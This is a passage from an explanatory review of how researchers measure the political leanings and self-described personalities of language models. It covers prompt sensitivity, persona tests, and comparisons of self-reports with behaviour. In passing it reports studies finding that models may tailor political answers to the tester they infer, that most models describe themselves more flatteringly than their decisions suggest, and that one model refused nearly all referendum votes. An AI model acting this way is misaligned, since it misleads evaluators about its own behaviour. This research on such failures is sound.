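- whether the question or the options came first
- whether letters or numbers labelled the answers
- the order of the labels and answers
- the length of the persona prompt, if there was one
- the wording of the persona prompt

These features can combine in 134,400 ways. Debevc and colleagues used 300 combinations for each model, persona and level of numerical precision. They chose the combinations by Latin hypercube sampling, which makes each value of a feature appear about equally often, so each language came up about 21 times. They tested each combination on all 62 statements, giving 18,600 readings per set of 300. They scored the probabilities of all four answers, so random draws of answers did not affect the result.

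To deal with order effects, they presented the answers in four ways: in the usual arrangement, with the answers reversed, with the letters or numbers reversed, and with both reversed. A model that always picks "A", or always picks whatever comes first, scores at one extreme of the scale in two arrangements and at the opposite extreme in the other two, so its average score is zero on both axes.

If the tester uses only one order of options, a model's habit of always picking the first can look like a strong political view. The first option is normally "strongly disagree", so this habit gives a score of about (0, +4.36), well into the authoritarian half of the compass. The economic statements cancel out, but the social ones are unevenly split, which leaves 19 with nothing to offset them. Moving an answer from the middle of the scale to one end changes the social score by about 0.235 points on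 average, so 19 statements would change it by roughly 4.5. The exact figure is slightly lower because the statements have different weights. If the tester reverses the options, the same habit puts the model equally far from the centre on the other side.

The four arrangements don't correct for acquiescence, which would still produce an off-centre social score.

### Splitting up the variation

The 300 combinations also show how much of the variation in a model's score comes from the prompt. If C is the score on one axis and s is a particular version of the prompt, the total variance is:

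Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

Answer uncertainty, E[Var(C | s)], is how much the score varies between runs of the same prompt because the model draws its answers at random. Prompt sensitivity, Var(E[C | s]), is how much the model's average score varies from one prompt to another.

Suppose a model averages −2 under one wording, with a variance of 1, and −4 under another, with a variance of 3. Answer uncertainty is the mean of the two variances, which is 2. Prompt sensitivity is the variance of the two averages, which is 1. The total variance is 3, so the standard deviation is about 1.7 points. A researcher who ran only the first wording, a thousand times, would get an average very close to −2 and might report it confidently without discovering that the second wording gives −4.

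Debevc and colleagues then divide the prompt sensitivity among the features they varied:

Var(E[C | s]) ≈ Σ σ(k)² + σ(res)²

Here σ(k) is the standard deviation due to feature k, such as language, and σ(res) is the residual standard deviation, which covers what the separate features don't explain, including the effects of particular combinations of features. The variances add up, so if language had a standard deviation of 0.7 points and the instruction 0.4, their combined standard deviation would be about 0.8 rather than 1.1.

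In the four largest models, the total variation in scores stayed about the same at every temperature the researchers tried. Lowering the temperature reduced answer uncertainty but made the scores more sensitive to the prompt. At temperature 0, a model that gives "agree" a probability of 51% will always agree, so the test looks perfectly repeatable, but a trivial rewording that lowers the probability to 49% will make the model always disagree.

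This is consistent with the results of Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*. They gave the test to four small open models in ten wordings, and varied the temperature and two other settings that control how a model chooses its words. The settings had almost no significant effect on the scores. The wording strongly affected the economic score, and affected the social score less consistently. On the 8Values questionnaire, the wording affected every scale in every model.

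### What a score near the centre means

A score near the centre of the compass can come from moderate answers, from strong answers that cancel each other out, or from answers that have little to do with the statements. To distinguish these cases, Debevc and colleagues looked at the most probable answer to each statement. They counted how many answers pointed left or libertarian, and how many were at either extreme ("strongly agree" or "strongly disagree"). They also adjusted the social figures for the uneven split between statements, so a model that ignored the content would score 50% for direction on both axes. Without a persona, the models scored as follows:

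| Model | Economic answers pointing left | Social answers pointing libertarian | Economic answers at an extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 57% | 61% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 70% | 61% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 55% | 55% | 58% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 59% | 60% | 56% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 65% | 64% | 74% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 67% | 69% | 67% |

The smallest Gemma model scored near the centre even though it chose an extreme answer to 79% of the economic statements, because its answers had no overall direction. The larger models leaned left and libertarian more consistently, though even the largest Gemma model gave answers in the opposite direction on about three statements in ten.

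The table also supports the explanation that small models look more centrist because they answer less consistently. As a model gets better at following the test, its score moves away from the centre even if its politics stay the same.

Telling a model to be a centrist mostly made its answers milder. With this persona, the largest Gemma model's share of extreme answers fell from 61% to 21% on economics and from 57% to 26% on social questions. Its share of left-leaning answers on economics fell only from 71% to 64%, and its share of libertarian answers on social questions hardly changed. The persona seems to have affected how strongly the model answered more than which side it took, although the test has no neutral option, which left few other ways to answer as a centrist.

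### Changing the language

Language was one of the largest influences on the scores, often moving them by about 0.5 to 0.8 points. The size of the shift did not depend simply on how widely a language is used, since Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian could move a score about as much as French or German. Personas kept roughly the same positions relative to one another in every language, so Debevc and colleagues think the models use largely the same political map across languages, with slight shifts caused by translation and language-specific habits.

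Even modest shifts in score can change how models rank. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave the Political Compass Test to five models, including GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large, in English, Spanish and French. In four or five of the ten pairs of models, the order reversed when the language changed from English to Spanish or French. Some of these reversals involved models with very similar scores. The general pattern held with independent translations, but the size and sometimes the direction of individual shifts depended on the wording and the questionnaire.

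Other results on the language of the prompt are less consistent. Weeber and colleagues, as cited by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, found negligible overall differences between five western European languages on 239 statements from voting-advice tools. This may be partly because they kept only the six of their 15 models that passed their robustness checks. Language can have a much larger effect on open-ended answers. *Clash of Languages* (2026) attributes five times as much of the systematic variation to the language of the prompt as to the choice of model.

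On international disputes, a change of language can also change which side a model takes. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-5, about 24 issues such as the status of Crimea and the dispute between Greece and Turkey over islands in the Aegean. They asked directly, added arguments for one or both sides, reversed the question, and, for 18 issues, used local languages. Changing the language had the greatest effect, and models tended to support the side whose language the researchers used. Small shifts in a political outlook shared across languages don't explain this very well. The models may have learned different accounts of a dispute from texts in each language.

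Alali and colleagues nonetheless found stable stances in 118 of the 216 model-issue pairs. Grok 3 mini changed its stance on only five issues and Mistral 7B on 19. Stability varies enough between models that a tester has to measure it for each one.

### Writing an answer before choosing

Debevc and colleagues also had the models write a free answer in English and then choose the option that matched it. The chosen option agreed with the stance in the text 95% of the time where both were clear, but only 75.3% for the smallest Gemma model. Compared with choosing directly, writing first moved scores by an average of 0.65 points to the left and 0.72 points in the libertarian direction. These shifts are uncertain because only 12 prompts per model matched exactly. When the Qwen models used their reasoning mode, in which they work through a question before replying, the shifts were larger (1.91 and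 1.54 points).

A comparison within the Qwen models had many more matching prompts. Their economic scores were 0.33 points further left in reasoning mode than in ordinary chat, but their social scores showed no consistent difference. Scores also varied less between prompts in reasoning mode, particularly on the social axis. The two modes used different temperatures and other settings, so reasoning may not be the only cause. Less variation does not make the new score more accurate, because the model may be settling more consistently on a different position.

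In the experiments by Röttger and colleagues, free writing had moved models' economic answers to the right. The two studies used different models and tasks, and together they suggest that no standard correction can turn a multiple-choice score into the score a model would get in prose.

### How far a persona can move the score

If a questionnaire measures anything about a model's politics, the score should change when the model plays someone with different views. The larger models' scores did. Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on economics without a persona, +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire and −7.42 as a Marxist. A preference for certain letters or positions could not have produced these shifts, because the four arrangements would have cancelled it out. Longer descriptions of a persona's beliefs shifted the larger models' scores more than short labels did, but made no difference to models with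 fewer than 8 billion parameters.

The models played some roles less well than others. The largest Gemma gave libertarian answers to 94% of the social statements as a left-wing libertarian, and authoritarian answers to 81% as a right-wing authoritarian. The models failed most clearly as left-wing authoritarians. In this role, the models other than the smallest Gemma gave left-wing answers to 74% of the economic statements on average, but authoritarian answers to only 48% of the social ones, slightly below chance. Only the largest Gemma exceeded 50% on the social statements, at 53%.

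Refusals can't explain the failure, because they made up only 0.04% of the written answers to social statements. The models often answered in the wrong direction for the test. In this role, the largest Gemma rejected "an eye for an eye" in favor of rehabilitation and addressing the social causes of crime. It also rejected a claim of racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality.

A socialist, even one who supports a one-party state, could plausibly say these things, but the test counts them as libertarian, so the questionnaire may be partly at fault. Debevc and colleagues also consider whether the training data contain few examples of this outlook or later training makes it harder to express, but their experiment can't separate these explanations.

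### What a tester can claim and should report

The direction of the lean survives most of these checks in capable models. It remained after Debevc and colleagues averaged over languages, layouts and instructions, and it appeared in individual answers as well as in the total. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) presented the same test with "agree" first and with "disagree" first, averaged the two, and still placed its baseline GPT model firmly in the left-libertarian quarter. In the 2026 audit, every model tested with a changed instruction still scored on the left, except Grok 4.1 Fast.

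A precise coordinate from one run does not survive a change of wording. In that audit, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 were half a point apart on economics, and a change of language alone could produce a difference that large in the models Debevc and colleagues tested. To rank two models that close together, researchers need to test both on many versions of the prompt, using the same versions for each.

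Anyone who publishes a score should therefore report:

- the exact prompt, model version, date and temperature
- how often the model declined to choose, and whether the prompt then forced it to
- the scores with the options in both orders, and how much they vary when the order stays the same
- the average and spread over several wordings, and over several languages if the claim is not limited to one
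- the share of individual answers that point in the claimed direction, compared with the share expected by chance
- the result of at least one task in which the model writes freely

Averaging the scores from the two scale orders makes sense only if the model engages with the questions in both. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) reports the midpoint between the scores on the usual and reversed scales because the researchers could not tell which was closer to the model's actual profile. It leaves out models that did not respond properly to both. A tester should also disclose anything the prompt reveals about the person asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) suggests that models may adapt their answers to whoever they infer is testing them.

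With this many choices, a tester could try several prompts and publish only the one that gave the most striking result. Khan and colleagues recommend pre-registration, in which researchers commit publicly to their methods before they collect answers. They also suggest that someone try to overturn the finding by changing the test.

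## Checking self-descriptions against behaviour

A chat model's score can stay the same however the questions are worded and still fail to predict what the model does outside the test. Psychologists say a test has predictive validity if its scores predict outcomes outside the test. To check this, a researcher gives models the questionnaire, measures their behaviour in a different task and correlates the two. A caution scale, for example, would have some predictive validity if the models that describe themselves as cautious also refused more borderline requests.

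That example compares different models, but researchers can also test one model under different system prompts or temperatures and check whether its behaviour changes along with its score. The two comparisons can give different results, since a scale might rank models correctly by caution even if no single model refuses more often when a new setting raises its caution score.

### How well questionnaires predict what people do

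Even in people, personality scores predict single acts poorly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites psychological research showing that a broad trait rarely correlates above about .20 with a specific behaviour, so it rarely accounts for more than roughly 4% of the variation. Stated intentions predict behaviour much better, with a correlation of about .47, which accounts for about 22% of the variation.

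Intentions have an advantage over trait ratings because the question names the act and the setting. People asked how many cards they intend to turn over in a particular game will answer about that game, while people asked whether they are "cautious" may be thinking mostly of driving, money or strangers. So if a model's Big Five scores barely predict its choices in one task, its self-reports may be no less predictive than a person's. The case against them is stronger if narrower questions, such as those about intentions, also fail to predict what the model does.

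### Coherent profiles that did not predict choices

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave six open models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, before and after the training that turns a language model into a chat model. After this training, the Big Five scores varied about 40% less between runs. The traits also correlated more as they do in people, with self-regulation rising with conscientiousness and falling with neuroticism. Taken alone, these results suggest that training gives a model a personality.

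The researchers then compared the self-reports of twelve chat models with their behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology:

- **Risk-taking:** the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carry penalties.
- **Implicit bias:** it pairs words for two social groups, such as typically White and Black names, with words such as "good" and "bad".
- **Honesty:** it answers factual questions, rates its confidence, and rates it again on review. The ratings should match its accuracy and each other.
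- **Sycophancy:** it answers a moral dilemma, then answers again after a user disagrees.

Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better when the researchers counted the direction of every link, significant or not. GPT-4o matched the human direction in 68% of cases and Qwen 235B in 82%, but only Qwen's result was clearly better than chance.

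A rate of 24% is well above the 5% expected by chance, so the self-reports and the behaviour were at least somewhat related. But a tester who reads a high agreeableness score as a sign of sycophancy assumes that the link runs in the same direction as it does in humans, and in these models that kind of assumption held only about half the time.

Han and colleagues also told the models to be agreeable or self-controlled. The models' questionnaire answers clearly reflected these instructions, but their behaviour mostly did not. The researchers could not reliably tell from a model's sycophancy whether it had been told to be agreeable, or from how it played the card game whether it had been told to be self-controlled.

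### Questionnaires and replies to ordinary requests

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues) used 104 real queries from chatbot conversations, an advice column and Reddit, which are closer to what people use chat models for than card games and word-pairing are. Each query came with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking and filled in questionnaires on values and personality. Comparing the ratings with the questionnaires showed which replies appeal to people with which traits.

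The researchers did not ask the eight open models to write anything. They calculated how probable each model found each ready-made reply, and scored a value or trait c as:

score(c) = (1/|S|) Σ(s) [(1/|R(s)|) Σ(r) log P(r | s)]

S is the set of queries with at least one reply linked to c, R(s) is the set of those replies for query s, and P(r | s) is the probability the model assigns to reply r. A model scores high on benevolence if it tends to assign high probability to benevolent replies. The researchers then ranked the ten Schwartz values and the five personality traits for each model and compared the rankings with those from questionnaires.

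The two values questionnaires correlated with each other at .74 on average, and two personality inventories correlated at .77. The correlation between questionnaires and replies was only about .3 for values, and .26 or .11 for personality, depending on the questionnaire. It varied widely between models, from .90 for Qwen 3 235B to −.50 for Gemma 3 27B on the longer personality inventory, although a ranking of only five traits can change a lot by chance.

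In people, the replies and the questionnaires measure some of the same things. Volunteers whose data the researchers had set aside gave higher ratings to replies that fitted their own questionnaire profiles. The questionnaires gave the models cues that the replies lacked. When asked whether an item measured a given trait or value, the models averaged .69 to .83 for questionnaire items and .09 for the replies, on a scale where 1 means no errors.

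This method is limited because it measures the probability of ready-made replies rather than what the model would write, and because longer replies have lower total probabilities whatever their content. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for length. They also found that the highest-ranked of the five ready-made replies typically came fourth when ranked alongside ten the model had generated, so the model could plausibly have written at least some of the five.

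### Three hundred statements written for models

Both studies used inventories designed for people, so chat models might still be able to describe themselves accurately in terms other than forgiveness and worry. Contreras tested this by comparing 25 models' behaviour with their answers to the 300 items written for chat models, most of them direct statements about their own habits.

The scales for the five tendencies that emerged from the direct statements were highly reliable by the usual standards, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least .93. The boldness and verbosity scales kept few reverse-keyed items, which may have inflated their alphas. The ranking of models was stable from run to run, but repeatability alone is not enough to make this a good questionnaire.

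To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests that invited the five tendencies without demanding them. Each model answered each request five times, giving 2,500 replies. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of these, with a median of 37 ratings per model, and three language models graded all 2,500, never judging models from their own developer. The correlations across the 25 models were:

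| Tendency | Self-report and people | Self-report and model graders | People and model graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

In the last column, people and model graders agreed at .51 on average, so the models did differ in visible ways. The models' descriptions of themselves hardly reflected those differences. If people and graders had also disagreed, the low figures in the other columns might have meant only that the models did not visibly differ, or that the ratings were mostly noise.

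Noisy ratings still lower any correlation. Contreras corrected for this with a standard formula, where r(x) is the reliability of the questionnaire and r(y) that of the ratings:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(r(x) × r(y))

For guardedness, this is −.14/√(.94 × .62), or about −.18. Guardedness is the most informative failure because people's ratings of it were the most reliable of the five. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as about average, but people rated it nearly two standard deviations above average.

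Verbosity was a partial exception. Self-described verbosity had a correlation of .40 with human ratings, or .71 after correction, though the uncorrected figure could plausibly be anywhere from −.18 to .70. But models that described themselves as wordy did not write noticeably more words (r = .12). Their self-descriptions seem to have reflected padding, such as disclaimers and offers of further help, more than length.

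Self-reports of responsiveness, which covers adapting to users and engaging with them, correlated at .53 with model graders' ratings but only .18 with people's. On a single test, this difference is unlikely to be chance (p = .04). A researcher who used only model graders would have concluded that the scale worked. Differences in length, formatting and exclamation marks did not explain the agreement between self-reports and model graders. Perhaps the same picture of a good assistant shapes both the self-reports and the model graders' ratings, but 25 models are too few to establish this.

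The study answers the objection about vocabulary fairly well. It asked models about their own habits, in terms that fit them, and grouped the statements by how models answered them. The self-reports still barely tracked behaviour, so human vocabulary can't be the only problem. The format could also be at fault, since items written as scenarios had ranked the models quite differently from direct statements. The behavioural test was also narrow, with only 20 requests. The confidence interval for the average correlation, from −.07 to .18, rules out a moderate link but not one as weak as the link between broad traits and behaviour in people.

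### Asking about intentions

The failure might also come from asking about general tendencies. Kocielnik and colleagues compared the Big Five with questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people's actions follow from their intentions, and that these depend on their attitude to the action, the social pressure they perceive and how much control they think they have. They gave 11 models the same kinds of task as in the earlier study. For each task, they wrote two questionnaires about opposite policies, such as relying on independent judgment or deferring to others when uncertain.

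Each model was run with each questionnaire under 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt, which gave about 54 observations per task. The correlations therefore show whether a model's behaviour changed along with its self-report, not whether models that report stronger intentions behave differently from other models.

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the intention questions predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people. Excluding implicit bias, the average correlation was .40. For each of the same tasks, the best Big Five trait had a correlation of only .06 or .07. Of 88 correlations between a trait and a task in a single model, three were significant, which is fewer than chance would normally produce, and two of those three were in the opposite direction from the one expected.

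Kocielnik and colleagues then put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations with the same settings. This is closer to real use, where a company might test a model in one conversation and rely on it in millions of others. The table gives the correlations for a leading question type in each task. The last column shows how similar a model's behaviour was, under the same settings, with and without the questionnaire earlier in the conversation.

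| Behaviour | Question type | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | Intention | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

### Common cause or priming

Kocielnik and colleagues explain the pattern with two ways a self-report can come to match behaviour. The first is a common cause, where training may shape both a model's self-reports and its behaviour, so the two match even across conversations that share no text. The second is priming, where a question about deferring to others can act as a mild instruction to defer, because the questionnaire and the model's answers remain in the conversation.

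For sycophancy, the match between self-description and behaviour looks like a result of priming. Models described their intentions fairly consistently in both arrangements (r = .59), but their behaviour changed. In three models, including Qwen 235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it nearly reversed, and the settings that produced the most deference after the questionnaire produced the least without it. The task measures how a model reacts to someone else's opinion, so other text in the conversation would be expected to affect the result. A safety test that asked about sycophancy and then measured it in the same conversation would find a strong match, but the tester could not use it to predict behaviour in later conversations.

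A common cause better explains the honesty result, since most of the correlation remained. The researchers call this provisional because their two honesty policies were not true opposites and they could not run one of their checks on them.

For implicit bias, a model's word pairings hardly depended on what came before them, but stronger intentions to be unbiased went with more stereotyped pairings. The effect was largest in the two Claude models. Kocielnik and colleagues compare it to people who try to suppress a bias and end up showing more of it, and suggest that safety training changes what models report more than their associations. They count this negative correlation as a success for the theory, which is a generous interpretation. Including implicit bias lowers the average for the same conversation from .40 to .25.

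Separate conversations may seem an unfair test, because a shared temperature and random seed connect them only weakly. The researchers strengthened the connection by giving the model the same detailed character in both. The characters made self-reports more stable in three quarters of cases, but none of the nine models that had failed with separate conversations now passed. For honesty, the correlation fell from .53 to .38. The two models that had passed, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, passed again, but with weaker correlations.

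Kocielnik and colleagues mention that self-reports may still help in choosing between models, because differences in self-report between models were associated with differences in behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with Contreras's results. Kocielnik and colleagues asked models about the specific tasks that followed, while Contreras asked about general habits. That difference may explain the conflicting results, but nobody has tested both sets of questions on the same models.

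### Decisions checked on people first

A prediction can also fail because the task measures the trait poorly. A card game, for example, may reveal little about conscientiousness in anyone. For *ActTraitBench*, Yang and colleagues tried their tasks on people and kept only the 11 in which decisions correlated with the matching part of a Big Five self-report. The correlations ranged from .21 for trust to .54 for productiveness. Participants entered a number from 0 to 99, such as points to share or a price to pay, then explained it in about 50 words. GPT-5.4 scored each response for the trait, and the researchers adjusted its scores to match the spread found in people.

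They measured the gap between self-report K and decisions D, both on a scale from 1 to 5, over the five traits i and M = 3 runs:

G = (1/M) Σ(m) (1/5) Σ(i) (K(i,m) − D(i,m))²

The average gap for humans was 0.445. Among the 14 models, GPT-4o had a smaller gap (0.283), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a similar one (0.505), and Gemini 3.1 Pro (1.834) and MiniMax M2.5 (2.170) had much larger ones.

GLM-5, for example, had a gap of 1.789. It gave itself 1.08 for neuroticism, almost the lowest possible score, but its decisions scored 3.39. Because the formula squares the differences, this one trait accounts for about 60% of the gap. Most of the models likewise described themselves as calmer than their decisions suggested, which is consistent with the flattering profiles that models usually give. The adjustment to human scores may exaggerate the contrast, since it tends to keep decision scores within an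 ordinary human range but allows extreme self-reports.

A small gap is not always a good sign, because a model that scores near the midpoint on both self-reports and decisions will have a small gap regardless. Qwen 3 1.7B had the smallest gap (0.189), and it scored close to the midpoint on most self-reports and decisions.

Yang and colleagues also asked models to play characters high or low in a trait. For 12 of the 14 models, the self-reports matched the assigned level more closely than the decisions did. The average gap shrank by 21% across 13 models when the researchers had each model write down its traits, say which ones the situation involved and plan a consistent response before deciding. This procedure also placed a self-description in the conversation just before the decision, so the improvement looks much like the effect of deliberate priming.

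### What carries over to political questionnaires

None of these tasks was political, so any lesson for political tests is an inference, and the analogy is imperfect. "I tend to be cautious" is a claim about the model's behaviour that can be false, whereas a model that agrees that "Rents should be capped" has at least taken that position once, though it may not take the same side in other tasks.

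The human benchmark suggests that this depends on how narrow the question is. A left–right score is like a broad trait, while an answer about rent caps is more like an intention. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* points out that a person's average ideology may reveal little about any one of their opinions, and finds that different models are strongly partisan on different issues. The study coded 46 survey answers as +1 for conservative and −1 for liberal and measured how much each respondent's answers varied. The average variance was 0.60 for models, about the same as for strong partisans, and 0.79 for the median voter. For answers coded this way, the variance is 1 minus the square of the average, so even a model as consistent as a strong partisan would depart from its overall lean on about 18% of questions.

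Song and colleagues told seven models to answer as left-wing or right-wing people and compared the change in the models' values with differences between real people in the European Social Survey. They scored the match from −1 (opposite direction) to +1 (same direction). On the longer values questionnaire, the score was .86 for the left-wing persona and .70 for the right-wing one. When they instead measured the probabilities of replies to real queries, the scores were .65 and −.69. The right-wing persona therefore produced convincing questionnaire answers, but it shifted the reply probabilities away from the values of right-wing people. The study covers role-play and general values, not a model's default position on policy, but it gives a reason not to rely on questionnaires to check whether a political persona has worked.

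*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared models' answers to a political questionnaire with their votes on real proposals. The questionnaire came from Smartvote, a Swiss voting-advice tool, and almost all members of the National Council elected in 2023 had also completed it. For the votes, models read the official summaries of 48 federal referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and chose yes or no. On the questionnaire, the models agreed most with the left-wing parties and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. In the referendums, they mostly agreed best with the centre and centre-right. Their agreement with the Social Democrats was 4 percentage points higher than with the Centre party on the questionnaire, but 22 points lower in the referendums.

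A model's place on the questionnaire's left–right axis did not predict which side it favoured in the referendums (ρ = −.25, p = .55). The result is inconclusive because it rests on only eight models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was left out because it refused nearly all the votes in the main test. With eight models, only a correlation of about .74 or more would have been significant. The models' Smartvote positions were also similar, which left little variation to predict from.

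The shift to the centre is better supported, since it appeared in all eight models, but its meaning is uncertain. Grok 4.20 voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Left-wing parties more often recommend change, so a habit of voting no looks like a move to the right. That habit can't explain the shift in GPT-5.4, which voted yes about half the time. GPT-5.4 matched the actual result in 97.9% of the votes, and may have remembered many of them. If the centre parties are usually on the winning side, memory alone would make a model look centrist. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy for referendums held after a model's release, though some models had few such referendums.

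A one-word vote is still a forced choice. Other votes on concrete proposals have also given different results. In the study of Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliamentary motions, models agreed most with left-wing parties, although they looked more moderate on a map of party positions.

*Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) compares the positions models choose with those they express in writing. The researchers collected 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries. For each post, models chose "support", "oppose", "neutral" or "not sure" under five wordings, replied to the politician, and quoted the post with a comment. Another model classified the written responses. For Gemma 3 12B, the researchers examined 2,000 cases and kept the 1,460 in which at least four of the five multiple-choice answers agreed. Even in these, the choice matched the reply only 59.8% of the time,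 and all three methods agreed in 48.9%.

A mismatch did not always mean the model had changed sides. Two people examined 30 mismatches, comprising 90 responses. They found 22 responses that agreed or disagreed only weakly, ten that missed the post's main point and nine that cited too little information. They also found five refusals, all in the multiple-choice format, and three errors by the classifying model. Many of these mismatches were therefore between a clear choice and a hedged or misdirected piece of writing.

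Where the methods agreed, most models supported posts by American Democrats more than posts by Republicans, so the lean found with questionnaires also appears outside them. Part of it could be a reaction to tone. Partisan attacks and accusations were among the things the models most often opposed in American posts, so a party whose politicians post more of them would get more opposition whatever its policies.

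The closest match between forced-choice answers and free writing is still the correlation of .58 that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found across ten contentious topics. This is well above the average correlation in any of the comparisons between personality scores and behaviour across models, as one would expect if narrow questions predict better than broad ones. But the study's open questions asked about the topic directly, which cued the models to take a side. Requests for a history lesson or a summary of a bill don't include that cue.

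## Judging the slant of ordinary written answers

When a chat model explains a policy, drafts a speech or summarizes the news, its reply may contain no opinion that a questionnaire could record. To test whether such writing is slanted, a researcher has to choose the requests, collect enough answers and decide what to count in them. These choices can affect the result more than which company's model is tested.

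### From a request to a score

Paul Röttger, who led the study of forced answers to the Political Compass Test, later helped build a set of more realistic requests. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) began with 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chat models. Filters and a model classifier reduced these to 32,100 English messages about political issues. The researchers grouped similar messages to find 212 issues that users bring up, from the legalisation of marijuana to the Yugoslav Wars. They also removed the issue from the messages that asked for help with writing, which left 3,916 different templates. Annotators kept the users' spelling, including errors such as "poeem".

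Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative wording, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". The neutral wording shows what a model writes by default, and the other two show whether it will argue the side a user asks for. The full set contains 212 × 3 × 3,916 = 2,490,576 requests.

The number of templates matters because a model can write a balanced essay and a one-sided social media post on the same issue. Röttger and colleagues used 1,000 templates in their experiments and counted a model as having a clear default on an issue if at least half its answers took the same stance. Templates are still plainer than most real requests, and a model may identify them as a test.

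The next step is to code each answer's framing, which means recording its stance, the arguments it includes, the emphasis each gets and the choice of words. Suppose a user asks for a short article on rent control. The model writes 120 words about families who could stay in their homes and 40 about "landlords' fears" that builders will build less, and it reaches no conclusion. Three quarters of the words favour rent control, and so does the contrast between "families" and "fears". A coder who looks only for a stated position will call the article neutral, and one who checks only whether both sides' arguments appear will call it balanced.

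Large studies usually record less than that. Röttger and colleagues code only stance, on a scale from 1 (argues only for) to 5 (argues only against), with 3 for neutral or mixed texts and a separate category for refusals. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues use the same scale in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), but they point out that texts favouring harsher criminal sentences may emphasise victims, public order or the authority of the state.

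OpenAI's internal test comes closer to measuring framing. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests*, a model grader checks answers for five faults: invalidating the user's view, escalating a charged question, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering the sides unequally, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than GPT-4o's and o3's. A drop in the total could come from any of the five faults, so the separate scores are more useful to someone concerned mainly with one-sided coverage.

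### What human coders and model graders get wrong

Human coders can apply a clear rule consistently. Two members of the IssueBench team coded 500 replies and disagreed on only 14. But the team had written the rules together, so the agreement shows that the rules were clear to the people who wrote them. Another team might draw the line between "mostly for" and "mixed" somewhere else. Coders' own politics also affect their judgments, just as Republicans in the user ratings perceived more slant than Democrats did in the same answers. Human coding is also slow, so studies with tens of thousands of texts rely on model graders.

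Röttger and colleagues tried 13 models as graders and chose Llama 3.1 70B. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases with false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.77 against the human codes. The score rose to 0.88 when they merged the "only" and "mostly" categories. The grader almost never mistook a text in favour for one against, so its results are a more reliable measure of which side a model's writing takes than of how much the model hedges.

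Graders can also be too lenient. Anthropic had GPT-5 check the scores that Claude graders gave to pairs of replies to opposing requests. The company's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

A less visible risk is that the grader has the same political lean as the models it grades. If it places the political centre too far left, it will code some left-leaning texts as neutral, and a second model with the same lean will code them the same way. High agreement between model graders therefore can't rule out this error, but human coders from both political sides could do so by checking a sample.

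### The Washington Post test

In June 2026 the Washington Post published a test that recorded only which side's arguments appeared in each answer. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, asked six models the 30 questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's user study. The topics included the death penalty, the electoral college, taxes on the wealthy and *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court decision that loosened limits on corporate election spending. The system prompt told the models to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade level, without using the first person or giving "the essay" a title. The user study used the same prompt with a longer word limit.

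A reporter read each answer, marked the phrases that supported a left-leaning or right-leaning position, and recorded whether the answer contained one or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments:

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
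| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

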